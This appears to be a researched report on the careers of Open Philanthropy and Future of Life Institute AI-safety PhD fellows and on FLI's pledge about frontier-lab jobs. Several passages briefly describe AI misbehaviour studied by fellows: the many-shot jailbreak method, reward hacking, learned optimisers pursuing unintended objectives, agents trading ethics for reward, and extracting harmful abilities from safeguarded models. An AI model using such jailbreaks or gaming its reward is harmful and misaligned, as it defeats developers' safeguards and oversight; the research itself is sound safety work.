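Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy's biographies let us sort all 16 fellows, including those whose present work is unknown, by how close they were to this research when they were funded.

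| Stated interest when funded | Class of 2021 | Class of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, or keeping increasingly capable AI safe | Burns | Anwar*, Chen*, Jenner*, Jin*, Laidlaw, Langosco, Treutlein* |
| Learning people's goals or values | Tan | Gleave |
| Something else | Davis, Jagadeesan, Mu | Andriushchenko, Huang, Kunin |

The fellows in the top row were working on different parts of the problem. Chen cared most about situations where mistakes have serious consequences and people can give the system little feedback. Treutlein was studying learned optimisation, in which training produces a model that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Both concerns are more relevant to future systems than to those of 2022.

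The sorting of some fellows depends on how their research is described. Open Philanthropy describes Jin's in terms of alignment. It says she was using causal inference, the study of what causes what, to make language models more robust as part of "inner alignment", which means making sure that a trained system pursues the objective it was given. She also wanted models to match human values, or "outer alignment", which means choosing the right objective in the first place. Jones's listing for FLI gives Jin's topics as language technology for social good and the connection between language processing and causality, and a reader with only that description would have put her in the bottom row.

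Huang wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning so that models would reason more rationally and intelligibly and take in new knowledge. That is a different goal from making models do what people want. Andriushchenko worked on robustness against adversaries and co-developed RobustBench, a standard test for it. It is disputed whether robustness work like his and that of Aditi Raghunathan, of the class of 2018, counts as safety research.

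Counting the top two rows together, two of the five fellows in 2021 and eight of the 11 in 2022 began close to alignment. All five co-funded fellows are in the top row, and FLI pays only for research on existential safety. Of the six whom Open Philanthropy funded alone, three began close to alignment, hardly a larger share than in 2021. This small difference doesn't show that FLI was responsible for the increase, because Open Philanthropy chose all 11, and leaving out the people whom FLI also wanted is bound to remove alignment researchers.

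Chance could also produce a gap this large. In a random split of these 16 people into groups of five and 11, the smaller group would get two or fewer of the ten alignment researchers about 24% of the time. For the top row alone, which has one fellow from 2021 and seven from 2022, the figure is 14%. The change looks more convincing alongside the class of 2018, which had no alignment researchers.

### Graduating after ChatGPT

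OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months after the last class received its awards. Mu and Gleave finished their doctorates in 2023, Tan finished in 2025, and Jagadeesan was still a PhD candidate in April 2025. Raghunathan and Ruth Fong, from the first class, had finished theirs by 2021, when there were far fewer jobs in AI safety.

Some of the new employers did not exist when these fellows applied. The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team to work on resistance to misuse, automated testing for weaknesses and methods of monitoring models. None of the ten people named in the announcement was among these 16 fellows.

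Mu may be doing similar work at the same company. In an undated copy of his website, he describes himself as a member of technical staff interested in using language in machine learning, for example by training or interpreting models with explanations in words. He wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking* with a group that included Mrinank Sharma, who later led the safeguards team. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A many-shot jailbreak fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, until the model follows the pattern.

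That is safety research by any definition, but one paper is not enough to tell what someone's job is mainly for, because frontier labs often put staff from several teams on a paper. Mu therefore counts under other work at a frontier lab, aim unclear, and the row for lab safety teams stays at zero for the fifth consecutive class.

More fellows in the later classes than in the earlier ones wanted to work on alignment, and more employers wanted to hire people who did. If many of the 2022 class turn out to be safety researchers, either change alone could explain it. Comparing fellows within a class is more informative than comparing classes, because fellows in the same class entered roughly the same job market with different interests.

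### Collin Burns, from two labs to a government post

Burns was about to start at Berkeley when he won the award. He wanted to do foundational work on making AI trustworthy and aligned, and was especially interested in using language to control and interpret models. The interview *Collin Burns on Alignment Research* introduces him as a second-year student focused on making language models honest, interpretable and aligned.

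The interview was about *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper he wrote with Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. A model can produce a false sentence even when it contains the information needed to produce a true one, for instance by imitating a common mistake. The paper's method searches the model's internal activity for a signal that behaves as truth would, so if a statement scores high, its negation should score low. The method doesn't need to be given any correct answers, so in principle it could work on questions that people can't answer.

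By 2024 Burns had pursued the same problem at OpenAI. He lists *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* first among his selected papers. His co-authors included Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's effort to align superhuman systems. In the experiments, a small, weak model labelled examples, and the researchers used those labels, errors included, to train a much stronger model. The weak model stood in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The strong model often outperformed the weak one, but not by as much as it could have if trained on correct labels.

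Burns moved to Anthropic in December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He continued to publish there, and the bibliography *Collin Burns* lists a June 2025 paper on drawing out language models' abilities without human supervision and a February 2026 paper on failures that arise from the data used in the later stages of training.

In April 2026, Burns went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government and was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, whose anonymous sources said that he started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was fighting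 the administration over limits on military uses of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, reports instead that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. In both accounts, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, got the job.

In March 2026 Burns would have counted as doing other work at a frontier lab. For a few days in April he arguably counted as working in government, and since then he has counted as "not found". His research interests may not have changed during that time, which is a reason not to read much into any single row of the count.

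### Leaving before the degree

There is no public record of any of the eight traced fellows leaving or pausing a doctorate for a job. The closest case is Burns, who was in his second year in 2022–23 and was a lead author on OpenAI research published in 2024, which leaves little time for an ordinary American doctorate. But he may have finished quickly or taken leave, and his website lists papers without mentioning a degree. Whether he completed the doctorate is unconfirmed, so he is not counted as having left.

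RAISE Summit's *Jared Quincy Davis*, a 2025 speaker biography, credits Davis with a Stanford PhD, though in 2022 he could easily have been mistaken for a dropout. He started his company that year, one year after winning a fellowship meant to support him through several years of study.

Laidlaw deferred only his award, and was already a doctoral student at Berkeley when he did so.

The most convenient records of PhD careers begin at graduation, so they miss students who leave before finishing. Berkeley's AI research lab, BAIR (2026), published a showcase of 37 students finishing their doctorates that year, many listed with their next employer. Laidlaw, Jenner and Treutlein were all doctoral students at Berkeley in 2022 or about to become so, and none of them is on the list. A researcher using only such lists couldn't tell whether they are still studying, finished in another year or took a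 job without completing the degree.

Counting only graduates would also overstate the share of fellows who went into academia and understate the share who went to AI labs. Universities hardly ever make someone a professor without a doctorate, while AI labs will hire a good second-year student, as Noam Brown's advice to students implies. In the class of 2021, for example, leaving out Burns, whose degree is unconfirmed, raises the academic share from two in five to two in four and removes the only fellow known to have worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

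### Two new professors

Tan Zhi-Xuan stayed at MIT until 2025. The 2021 biography describes Tan's interest in how a computer could work out people's goals and values from a realistic model of how they think, including the limits on their reasoning. In August 2025, Tan started at the National University of Singapore as a Presidential Young Professor, a form of assistant professorship, according to Tan's website.

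The central technique is inverse planning. A planning program starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals would explain them, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal after the system sees what the person did. It is proportional to the probability that the person would act that way if they had the goal, multiplied by the probability of the goal beforehand. Suppose a household robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting tea or soup. The owner then reaches for the kettle, and the robot puts the chance of that at 80% for someone making tea and 20% for someone making soup. The probability of tea rises from 50% to 80%, and the robot can fetch a cup without waiting for an instruction.

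People's mistakes make their goals harder to infer. If the robot assumes that its owner plans perfectly, a wrong turn on the way to the kettle looks like evidence that the owner never wanted tea. One of Tan's papers, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, models people as planners who look only so far ahead, so that the system can infer a person's goal even from a failed attempt.

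*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a later paper that took Tan and three colleagues two years, argues that preferences represent human values poorly. It proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. The NUS Computing page *Tan Zhi Xuan* lists AI safety and alignment among the professor's research interests and mentions advisory roles at two alignment non-profits. The lab's main theme is cooperation, both among people and between people and machines.

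Tan is better described as a case of retention than of entry. The 2021 biography doesn't mention danger or safety, but it does mention inferring human values, which is a standard alignment problem, and Tan's later research grew directly out of that problem.

Jagadeesan's career is harder to classify. At Berkeley she studied the incentives that automated decisions create and how to keep decisions fair when they are made in several stages. One of her three advisers was Steinhardt, who also worked with Burns. The University of Pennsylvania's *Our Faculty* page now lists her as an assistant professor of computer and information science.

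Jagadeesan studies AI as a market. The usual expectation that a better model serves its users better assumes a single provider. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, a 2023 paper she lists, shows mathematically that when companies compete for users, a technical improvement available to all of them can lower the overall accuracy users get. One reason is that better data can lead every company to cater to the same majority, leaving no company that serves the remaining users well.

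Another of her papers, written with Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and Steinhardt, is closer to safety. It studies what happens when a language model's output affects the world and the results come back to it as input. A model told to make social media posts more engaging can, after a few rounds and without being retrained, also make them more toxic, because toxicity attracts attention. In the abstract for an April 2025 talk at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Steering Machine Learning Ecosystems of Interacting Agents*, she named safety violations and market concentration as unintended results of interactions between agents. This concern is about markets and society more than the dangers of advanced AI, so her work, like that of Lydia T. Liu, the 2019 fellow who studies automated decisions, counts as safety research only under the widest definition.

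### Two founders

Gleave was the most senior member of the class of 2022. He began his doctorate in 2017 and left the Center for Human-Compatible AI's student list in 2023, so the fellowship can't have paid for much more than his last year.

He was already well known by then. Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a rule that scores what they do. Developers often have a program learn this rule from people's behaviour or judgements, and then need to check it. Two rules can look different and still lead to identical behaviour, for example when one doubles every score in the other. Gleave's EPIC distance ignores such differences and measures those that can change behaviour, without the computation needed to train a system on each rule.

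He also showed that an AI player can beat another with actions that look almost random but put the opponent in situations it has never learned to handle. The Center for Human-Compatible AI describes both results on its people page. When Open Philanthropy chose him, he was investigating whether systems that outperform humans at a narrow task have the same weakness, which would mean that a system can be very good at a task and still be unreliable at it.

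On a Foresight Institute page, he says the purpose of his non-profit, FAR AI, is "to incubate and accelerate new alignment research agendas", and that he was fortunate to have an Open Philanthropy fellowship. He clearly counts as retention, since he was an established alignment researcher before the award. Founders also create jobs for others, which a table of destinations can't show.

Davis founded a company, Foundry, that rents out AI chips to people building AI. As a Stanford student he had to book time on a shared block of such chips through an online spreadsheet, according to TWIML's *Jared Quincy Davis*. He had also worked on DeepMind's deep learning team, and in *Introducing Foundry*, Davis (2024) recalls that Google began to spend more on computing than on its staff while he was there. Garfinkle (2024) reported in *Foundry comes out of stealth with a $350 million valuation* that the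 company announced $80 million of investment in March 2024, at that valuation. Foundry took the name Mithril in August 2025, and Lightspeed, one of its investors, still lists Davis as chief executive on its page *Mithril*.

Making computing cheaper and easier to get is capabilities work by definition. It is also consistent with Davis's Open Philanthropy biography, which says he hoped that advances in AI would speed up technological progress. According to the biography, his research was about the computing and memory needed to model complex systems. He had not been doing safety research, so his move into business does not lower retention. Cheaper chips may also help academic safety researchers, though that would be a side effect of the company's business. Davis also chairs Foundry Institute, a non-profit that works on gaps in access to computing.

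### The two still in view as students

Neither Anwar nor Laidlaw appears to have left the field. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists Anwar as a Cambridge doctoral student, so he was helping to train newcomers to AI risk research during his own PhD. He had told Open Philanthropy that he wanted to find out what makes human-aligned systems difficult to build, especially when people's preferences change over time or several agents have to plan together.

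Laidlaw's papers provide more detail, though they don't show whether he has graduated. ML Anthology's *Laidlaw, Cassidy* lists 22 publications, including a 2025 paper on assistance games that he wrote with his advisers, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, and other coauthors. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows, so the system has to learn the goal while helping with it. The idea was years old but required too much computation for all but small problems, and the paper is about making it work at a larger scale.

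Another 2025 paper is about reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Designers usually score systems on a proxy that is easy to measure and tends to correlate with the real goal. Laidlaw and his co-authors define reward hacking as the point where that correlation breaks down because the system pursues the proxy too hard. Laidlaw's research has stayed very close to the alignment work he described in 2022.

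### What five and eleven people can show

Too little is known about the class of 2022 to usefully compare how many fellows from each year became academics. The class of 2021 has two professors on record, and Burns would be a third academic if he has taken a university post. The class of 2022 has none on record but could have as many as ten, since only Gleave is known to be somewhere else.

The same problem affects the measures that matter more for AI safety. In the figures below, safety research includes research on alignment or on learning people's values. The lower figure in each range assumes that every doubtful or untraced fellow is now doing something else, and the higher figure assumes that they all do safety research.

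| Measure | Class of 2021 | Class of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 1 to 2 of 2 | 2 to 8 of 8 |
| Entry | 0 to 2 of 3 | 0 to 3 of 3 |

Among the 2021 fellows, it is doubtful whether Burns stayed in alignment and whether Mu and Jagadeesan entered it. All five traced fellows who began close to alignment were still working on it when last seen. Of the three who began elsewhere, one is in the computing business, and it is debatable whether the other two moved into alignment. This is what one would expect if people mostly carry on with what they were already doing, but alignment researchers are also easier to find. Gleave and Anwar turned up on the pages of AI safety organisations, which would not list someone who had left for a bank or a games company.

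If the missing eight were found, we would know what happened to these fellows, but we would still know little about what a similar programme would achieve with others. If two of five fellows become professors, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 5% to 85%. Five professors in a fully traced class of 11 would narrow it only to between 17% and 77%. Small classes are more useful for disproving general claims than for estimating rates. Davis's case alone refutes the claim that everyone Open Philanthropy funded out of concern about AI risk went on to work on reducing it.

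## Where the Future of Life Institute fellows went, and its pledge on lab jobs

Ten of the 51 fellows received an award from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) but not from Open Philanthropy. Only two of them, Stephen Casper and Caspar Oesterheld, have a confirmed doctorate. Casper became an assistant professor at Harvard and Oesterheld joined a safety non-profit. Two graduates are too few for a meaningful percentage.

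Two other fellows took jobs at frontier labs without a confirmed degree. Erik Jones was a researcher at Anthropic in April 2025, and Alexander Pan works on safety at xAI while finishing his doctorate. FLI now discourages such moves by asking new fellows to promise to give half their pay to charity if they join a frontier lab soon after the fellowship. This is the only explicit financial condition on later jobs found in either programme.

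| Fellow and class | Research interest when funded | Doctorate | Latest confirmed work | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Pan, 2022 | Alignment and robustness | Berkeley; unfinished | Safety work at xAI, alongside the doctorate | March 2026 |
| Erik Jones, 2022 | Predictable, reliable systems aligned with human preferences | Berkeley; degree not confirmed | Researcher, Anthropic | April 2025 |
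| Stephen Casper, 2022 | Tools for interpretable and robust AI | MIT; finished | Assistant professor of public policy, Harvard | Undated, probably after April 2026 |
| Caspar Oesterheld, 2023 | Not established | Carnegie Mellon; finished | Technical staff, Redwood Research | Undated |
| Kayo Yin, 2023 | Inner workings of language models; signed languages | Berkeley; unfinished | Doctoral student | June 2026 |
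| Yawen Duan, 2023 (now listed under 2026) | Not established | Oxford; unfinished | Senior researcher, Safe AI Forum, alongside the doctorate | Undated |
| Angira Sharma, 2024 | Aligning AI with changing human goals | Oxford; degree not confirmed | Not found | October 2024 |
| Luke Bailey, 2024 | Robustness of AI models | Stanford; unfinished | Doctoral student | Undated, from his first year |
| Jared Moore, 2025 | Not established | Stanford | Not yet searched for | None |
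| Samyak Jain, 2025 | Not established | Berkeley | Not yet searched for | None |

| Destination | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Academic post | 1 |
| Safety or societal-impact team at a frontier lab | 0 |
| Other work at a frontier lab | 1 |
| Own company or other industry | 0 |
| Safety non-profit or government | 1 |
| Still studying | 4 |
| Not found | 1 |
| Not yet searched for | 2 |
| All fellows | 10 |

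The count for lab safety teams is zero because everyone with an unfinished doctorate is listed under "still studying". If fellows were counted by job, Pan would move to the lab safety row and Duan would join Oesterheld in the non-profit row.

### The two graduates

When FLI chose Casper, he was looking for mostly automated ways to find and fix flaws in how neural networks handle concepts that people can understand. In 2023 he wrote a paper with two of the co-funded fellows, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. His Harvard Kennedy School profile, *Stephen Casper*, lists a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and his writing for the International AI Safety Report. According to the same profile, he "never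 has and never will work for big tech". A conference still billed him as an MIT student in April 2026, according to Imagination in Action's *Stephen Casper*, so the Harvard job is probably only months old.

Oesterheld works on what he calls conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions where nobody can check the answer and argument is the best way to make progress. *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, says he is trying to make models better at it and has done much of this work with Anthropic. He counts as a safety researcher because Redwood Research is a safety organisation and MATS lists his focus as controlling and monitoring AI. The project description alone would leave his aim in doubt, since making models reason better sounds like capabilities work.

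### The two at frontier labs

Jones told FLI in 2022 that he wanted to make future systems more predictable and better aligned with human preferences. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) lists Anthropic as his employer but doesn't name his team, so he is counted under "other work at a frontier lab."

His research aim is easier to establish. His dblp bibliography, *Erik Jones*, lists a 2025 paper on how adversaries can misuse combinations of models that are each safe, and a 2026 paper on drawing out harmful abilities by training a model on the outputs of another model that has safeguards. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards team, co-wrote the 2026 paper. Jones is the last author on both of his 2026 papers, which in machine learning usually marks the person who supervised the work. These papers are better evidence of a research aim than the single paper available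 for Jesse Mu, the 2021 Open Philanthropy fellow at the same company.

Pan says he works on safety at xAI. His interests are interpretability and monitoring for AI agents. One of his papers presents a language model trained to describe in ordinary words what is going on inside a model, and another measures how far AI agents give up ethical behaviour to earn more reward. Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 Open Philanthropy fellow, co-wrote three of Pan's papers.

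Three of the ten fellows, Jones, Pan and Yin, learned the field in the same Berkeley research group under their adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, so the ten are not independent cases.

### The other six

Duan's record is the hardest to interpret, because FLI moved him from the class of 2023 to the class of 2026 between August and October 2026. FLI does not explain the change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Yawen Duan*, he has a master's degree from Cambridge and is now a doctoral student at Oxford and a senior researcher at Safe AI Forum, where he works on cooperation over AI safety between China and other countries. He previously led work at Concordia AI on a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, published with Shanghai AI Lab. If he first received the award in 2026, his job at Concordia came before the funding and can't be a result of it.

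Yin was still a student in June 2026, dividing her time between interpretability and language technology for signed languages. Bailey writes in *Luke Bailey* that he wants to make AI models safer and more robust. He also calls himself a first-year student, but that is probably out of date because he was in the class of 2024.

The two sources on Sharma, both titled *Angira Sharma*, conflict. The University of Oxford's gives a leaving date of 2 October 2024, while the Future of Life Institute's still describes Sharma as a current doctoral student at Oxford. The leaving date doesn't show whether Sharma graduated, and no later job is on record.

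Moore and Jain are probably still studying, one year into a five-year award. FLI's list places them at Stanford and Berkeley, but it isn't a reliable guide to current jobs, since it still lists Casper at MIT and Jones at Berkeley. It also lists Zhijing Jin, one of the co-funded fellows, as an assistant professor at Toronto, which fills a gap in the career information for Open Philanthropy's class of 2022.

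Five of the ten fellows clearly still do safety research: Casper, Oesterheld, Jones, Pan and Duan. Yin's interpretability work may count as safety research, Bailey's statement is too old to show that he stayed, and nothing recent is known about the other three. So between five and ten of the ten have stayed in the field. None is known to have left, though a fellow who had left would be harder to find.

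### What the pledge requires

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks all fellowship recipients to confirm that they know its view of certain jobs and to agree to a financial condition. The condition applies to companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them) and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation of AI. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. It considers moving from the fellowship to such a company "a net negative for humanity", even if the fellow joins a safety team.

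A fellow who takes one of these jobs within two years of finishing the fellowship agrees to give away half of their gross pay each month, including any bonuses and stock options. The money goes to a charity that both the fellow and FLI accept.

The pledge covers jobs at the companies but doesn't mention other links with them. A new fellow could apparently do as Oesterheld does, working closely with Anthropic while employed by a non-profit, without penalty. The pledge is less clear about someone who leaves for a lab halfway through the doctorate, because the two years run from "completing" the fellowship and that person never completes it. It is also unclear whether the pledge covers a summer internship during the degree.

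The regulation test could also become harder to apply. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Supporting tools to slow down later is weaker than pushing for binding rules now, and the signatories signed as individuals. FLI still named all five companies in October and has not said what one of them would have to do to get off the list.

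### A worked example

The pledge's wording sets a deadline for taking the job but no end date for the payments. Suppose a fellow, Ben, joins one of the named companies six months after his fellowship ends, on $400,000 a year in salary, bonus and stock. He would give half of that, which is $200,000 a year, or about $16,667 a month. His total would depend on how long he had to keep paying.

| Reading of the pledge | Months of payments | Total given |
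|---|---|---|
| Payments stop two years after the fellowship ends | 18 | $300,000 |
| Payments last two years from the day he starts | 24 | $400,000 |
| Payments last as long as the job, here five years | 60 | $1,000,000 |

The last reading fits the grammar best, since "within 2 years" describes when the fellow takes the job and nothing limits the donations. But it has the odd result that a fellow who joined after 23 months would owe half their pay for as long as they stayed, while one who joined after 25 months would owe nothing. Under the first reading, the fellow who joined after 23 months would owe only one month's donation, which seems more sensible. FLI may have meant either, so Ben would be wise to ask before signing.

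Tax could make the pledge more expensive than it looks, because fellows give half of their pre-tax pay. If Ben's average tax rate were 30% and his donations were fully deductible, he would pay $60,000 in tax and keep $140,000 a year. If he could deduct nothing, he would pay $120,000 and keep $80,000. Fellows with stock options in a private company may also be unable to sell their shares when a payment is due.

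On any of these readings, waiting costs less. Ben could spend two years as a postdoc or at a non-profit and then join the same company with no obligation. For a fellow determined to work at a lab, the pledge may affect when they join more than whether they do.

### Whom the pledge binds

FLI has not published the date when it added the pledge. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's September 2021 summary of the original terms mentioned no condition on later jobs. The earliest known copy of the pledge, on FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page, is from 8 November 2025, so FLI probably introduced it between those dates.

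Applications for the PhD class of 2026 closed on 21 November 2025, so it is the first class the pledge is known to cover. Duan, who is now listed in that class, is the only one of the ten fellows traced here who has probably signed the pledge, and he works at a non-profit. Moore and Jain, in the class of 2025, may or may not have been asked to sign. There is no sign that FLI asked earlier classes to sign retroactively, so there is no basis for saying that Jones or Pan made the pledge or broke it.

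The condition is missing from the terms of FLI's US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships, although AI companies hire policy researchers too.

No public record shows FLI applying the pledge, whether through a donation, an agreed charity or an excused fellow. FLI also does not say how it would check a fellow's pay or what would happen if the fellow refused. The lack of records is weak evidence about whether the pledge works, because FLI may not have had occasion to apply it yet. Someone who started a five-year doctorate in 2026 would finish in 2031, and the two-year window would close in 2033.

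### Is a lab safety job a success?

FLI states its view of lab jobs in the pledge without arguing for it. The closest thing to a published argument is an essay by its president, MIT professor Max Tegmark. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) divides people who worry about AI into two camps. One thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so its own company or country should build it first and safely. The other thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark, who is in the second camp, writes that the first tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. These two differences between the camps match the pledge's two tests, though the wording is slightly different.

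In FLI's AI safety index of late 2025, a panel of academics and governance experts graded eight companies, and every one got a D or an F for existential safety, according to Fortune (2025). Tegmark said the companies are pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

All this is an argument against the companies. It extends to their safety teams only if safety researchers help the companies race. They could, because research that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and a respected safety team makes the company look more trustworthy to governments. A salary can also keep people quiet. Tegmark recalls someone at a top company who would have signed a public statement against racing to superintelligence but feared for his career.

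A company can also dissolve its safety team whenever it wants. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that in 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superhuman AI, promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and later dissolved it. A fellow who had joined that team to reduce risk would have had no say in the decision.

People who consider these jobs a success point first to the access they give researchers to advanced models. Evan R. Murphy, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives substantial weight to the possibility that labs training very advanced systems will see ways to align them that more distant researchers can't. For example, Collin Burns and his colleagues ran their experiments on weak models supervising strong ones at OpenAI, which had the strong models they needed. The companies also employ many of the people who do this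 work full time, so researchers who avoid these companies cut themselves off from a large part of the field.

One commenter on Tegmark's essay also wants global coordination, but wants people to invest in safety in case the race continues, and thinks a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop by itself. The strategic argument is that if the race will happen anyway, a lab with a good safety team is better than one without. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a longer response, calls the division into two camps counterproductive.

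Defenders of FLI's position can point to Oesterheld's work with Anthropic as an example of access without a job, though an outside researcher gets only the access the company agrees to give. Defenders can also object that every participant in a race believes "the race will happen anyway." That is a fair complaint about the companies' leaders, but a new graduate choosing where to work has very little influence over whether the race happens.

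The pledge doesn't account for the benefit of lab insiders speaking out. Their warnings carry weight because they have worked on the technology. When the AI insider Jacob Coxon warned about it in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Fortune, 2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The same article mentions earlier resignations over safety at Anthropic and OpenAI, which FLI could reasonably cite as evidence that safety staff often can't change things from the inside.

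The effect of a fellow taking a lab job depends on what would happen if the fellow turned it down. If the company would hire someone almost as good, the harm that FLI fears and the benefit that Murphy hopes for are both only as large as the difference between the two candidates. If good safety researchers are so scarce that the post would stay empty, the company might slow down, or it might release its models with less testing. FLI's position depends on the company slowing down, or at least losing credibility. Nobody has published evidence on which of these happens.

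The published arguments for FLI's position are therefore much stronger about the companies than about their safety staff. Tegmark himself says it would be "oversimplified" to claim that funding from frontier AI companies predicts which camp a person belongs to. Yet the pledge treats a researcher who tests for dangerous behaviour the same as one who makes models faster. A simple rule is easier to apply, and FLI may think that fellows would otherwise talk themselves into exceptions, but the rule can still be wrong in some cases.

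The disagreement affects how to score the ten fellows. Five have a known job, including two who combine it with a doctorate, and all five do safety research. If the only measure is whether fellows stayed in safety research, all five are successes. On FLI's assessment, the jobs at Anthropic and xAI would count as harmful, leaving three successes. Someone who thinks safety work matters most at the companies building the models might rank those two jobs highest. FLI has not published such a scorecard, and says it is "immensely proud" of everything its fellows have accomplished.

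### Who still applies

The pledge can affect who joins a class of fellows, not only which jobs they take later. A student who hopes to work at a frontier lab may not apply, or may accept another fellowship without the condition, while one who would never work at such a lab gives up nothing by signing. Casper, for example, rules out big tech of his own accord, and his class apparently never had to sign.

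Suppose ten strong students would have applied under the old terms, four hoping for a lab job and six with no interest in one. FLI adds the pledge, the four get their funding elsewhere, and FLI fills its class from the other six. Some years later, none of its fellows works at a lab, whereas about 40% would have without the pledge. All ten students have ended up where they would have gone anyway, so the pledge looks successful only because FLI no longer counts the four who went to labs.

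The pledge probably affects both the jobs fellows choose and who applies. Some students start a PhD without knowing what job they will want when they finish, and a promise made at the start could tip a close decision later. The pledge could also attract people who distrust the companies and like a funder that openly shares their distrust.

Students with other offers can refuse the pledge most easily. Existing PhD students qualify only if they lack other funding, so they are the least able to object to a condition on a job some years away. If the strongest applicants can find money elsewhere, the pledge may drive away some of the people FLI most wants, including some who would have stayed in universities anyway but dislike being told to.

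Comparing where fellows went before and after the pledge could not separate these effects, even if the classes were far larger. It would help to know how many people applied under each set of terms, how many turned down an offer because of the pledge, and where those people went. FLI has published none of these figures, and applications are paused, so no new round is producing more data.

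## How the fellows compare with other AI PhDs and with short safety programmes

Of the 51 fellows, ten have academic posts, seven work in industry, three work at safety non-profits and five are still studying. The ten academics include Zhijing Jin, whom the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists as an assistant professor at Toronto. The current work of the remaining 26 fellows is unknown, in most cases because nobody has looked them up yet.

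| Destination | Open Philanthropy 2018–2020 | Open Philanthropy 2021–2022 | FLI only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic post | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Safety or societal-impact team at a frontier lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other work at a frontier lab | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Own company or other industry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety non-profit or government | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Still studying | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
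| Not found | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Not yet searched for | 14 | 7 | 2 | 23 |
| All fellows | 25 | 16 | 10 | 51 |

Half of the 20 fellows with a known job are academics, compared with about a third of new AI PhDs. Part of that gap may exist only because professors are easy to find.

Missing records matter more here than sampling error. Of the 51 fellows, 25 have a known destination, and ten of those (40%) are academics. Tracing the other 26 would give the academic share for the whole group with no margin of error. A funder needs a margin of error only when using these fellows to predict what future fellows will do. If the 25 were a random draw from everyone such a programme might fund, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 23% to 59%.

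Because the record is missing 26 of the 51 fellows, the total number of academics could be from ten to 36. Even if the record were complete and showed 20 academics, the interval for the share of future fellows who become academics would be 27% to 53%.

The count of safety researchers is less complete. On the narrow definition used for the early classes, with alignment research included, ten fellows do safety research: Ilyas, Choi, Tan, Gleave, Anwar, Casper, Oesterheld, Jones, Pan and Duan. Another ten clearly do something else. The remaining 31 are untraced or their current aim is unclear, so the share doing safety research is between about 20% and 80%.

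### Where other AI PhDs go

In 2011, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada split almost evenly between industry (40.9%) and academia (41.6%), according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). By 2022 industry's share had risen to 70.7% and academia's had fallen to 20.0%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that by 2024 industry's share had fallen to 62.75% and academia's had risen to 31.59%, though press articles still quote the 2022 figures as current.

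The same report gives industry's share as 65%, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. Those percentages leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation, so they can't be compared with the older 70.7%. When everyone is included, industry's share fell by about eight percentage points in two years.

Companies hired slightly more new AI PhDs in 2024 (288) than in 2022 (280), while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth in new AI PhDs to academia, but by its own counts 66 of the 80 additional graduates went to academia, eight to industry and six to government. It concludes that the figures are evidence against a brain drain from universities.

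The shift away from industry may not last. The AI figures come from the Computing Research Association's (CRA) annual Taulbee Survey of university departments, and they stop at 2024. The survey's 2025 results cover all computing PhDs, not only those in AI. In the departments that answered every year, industry's share of American computing PhD graduates with a known job fell from 63.1% in 2022 to a low of 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025.

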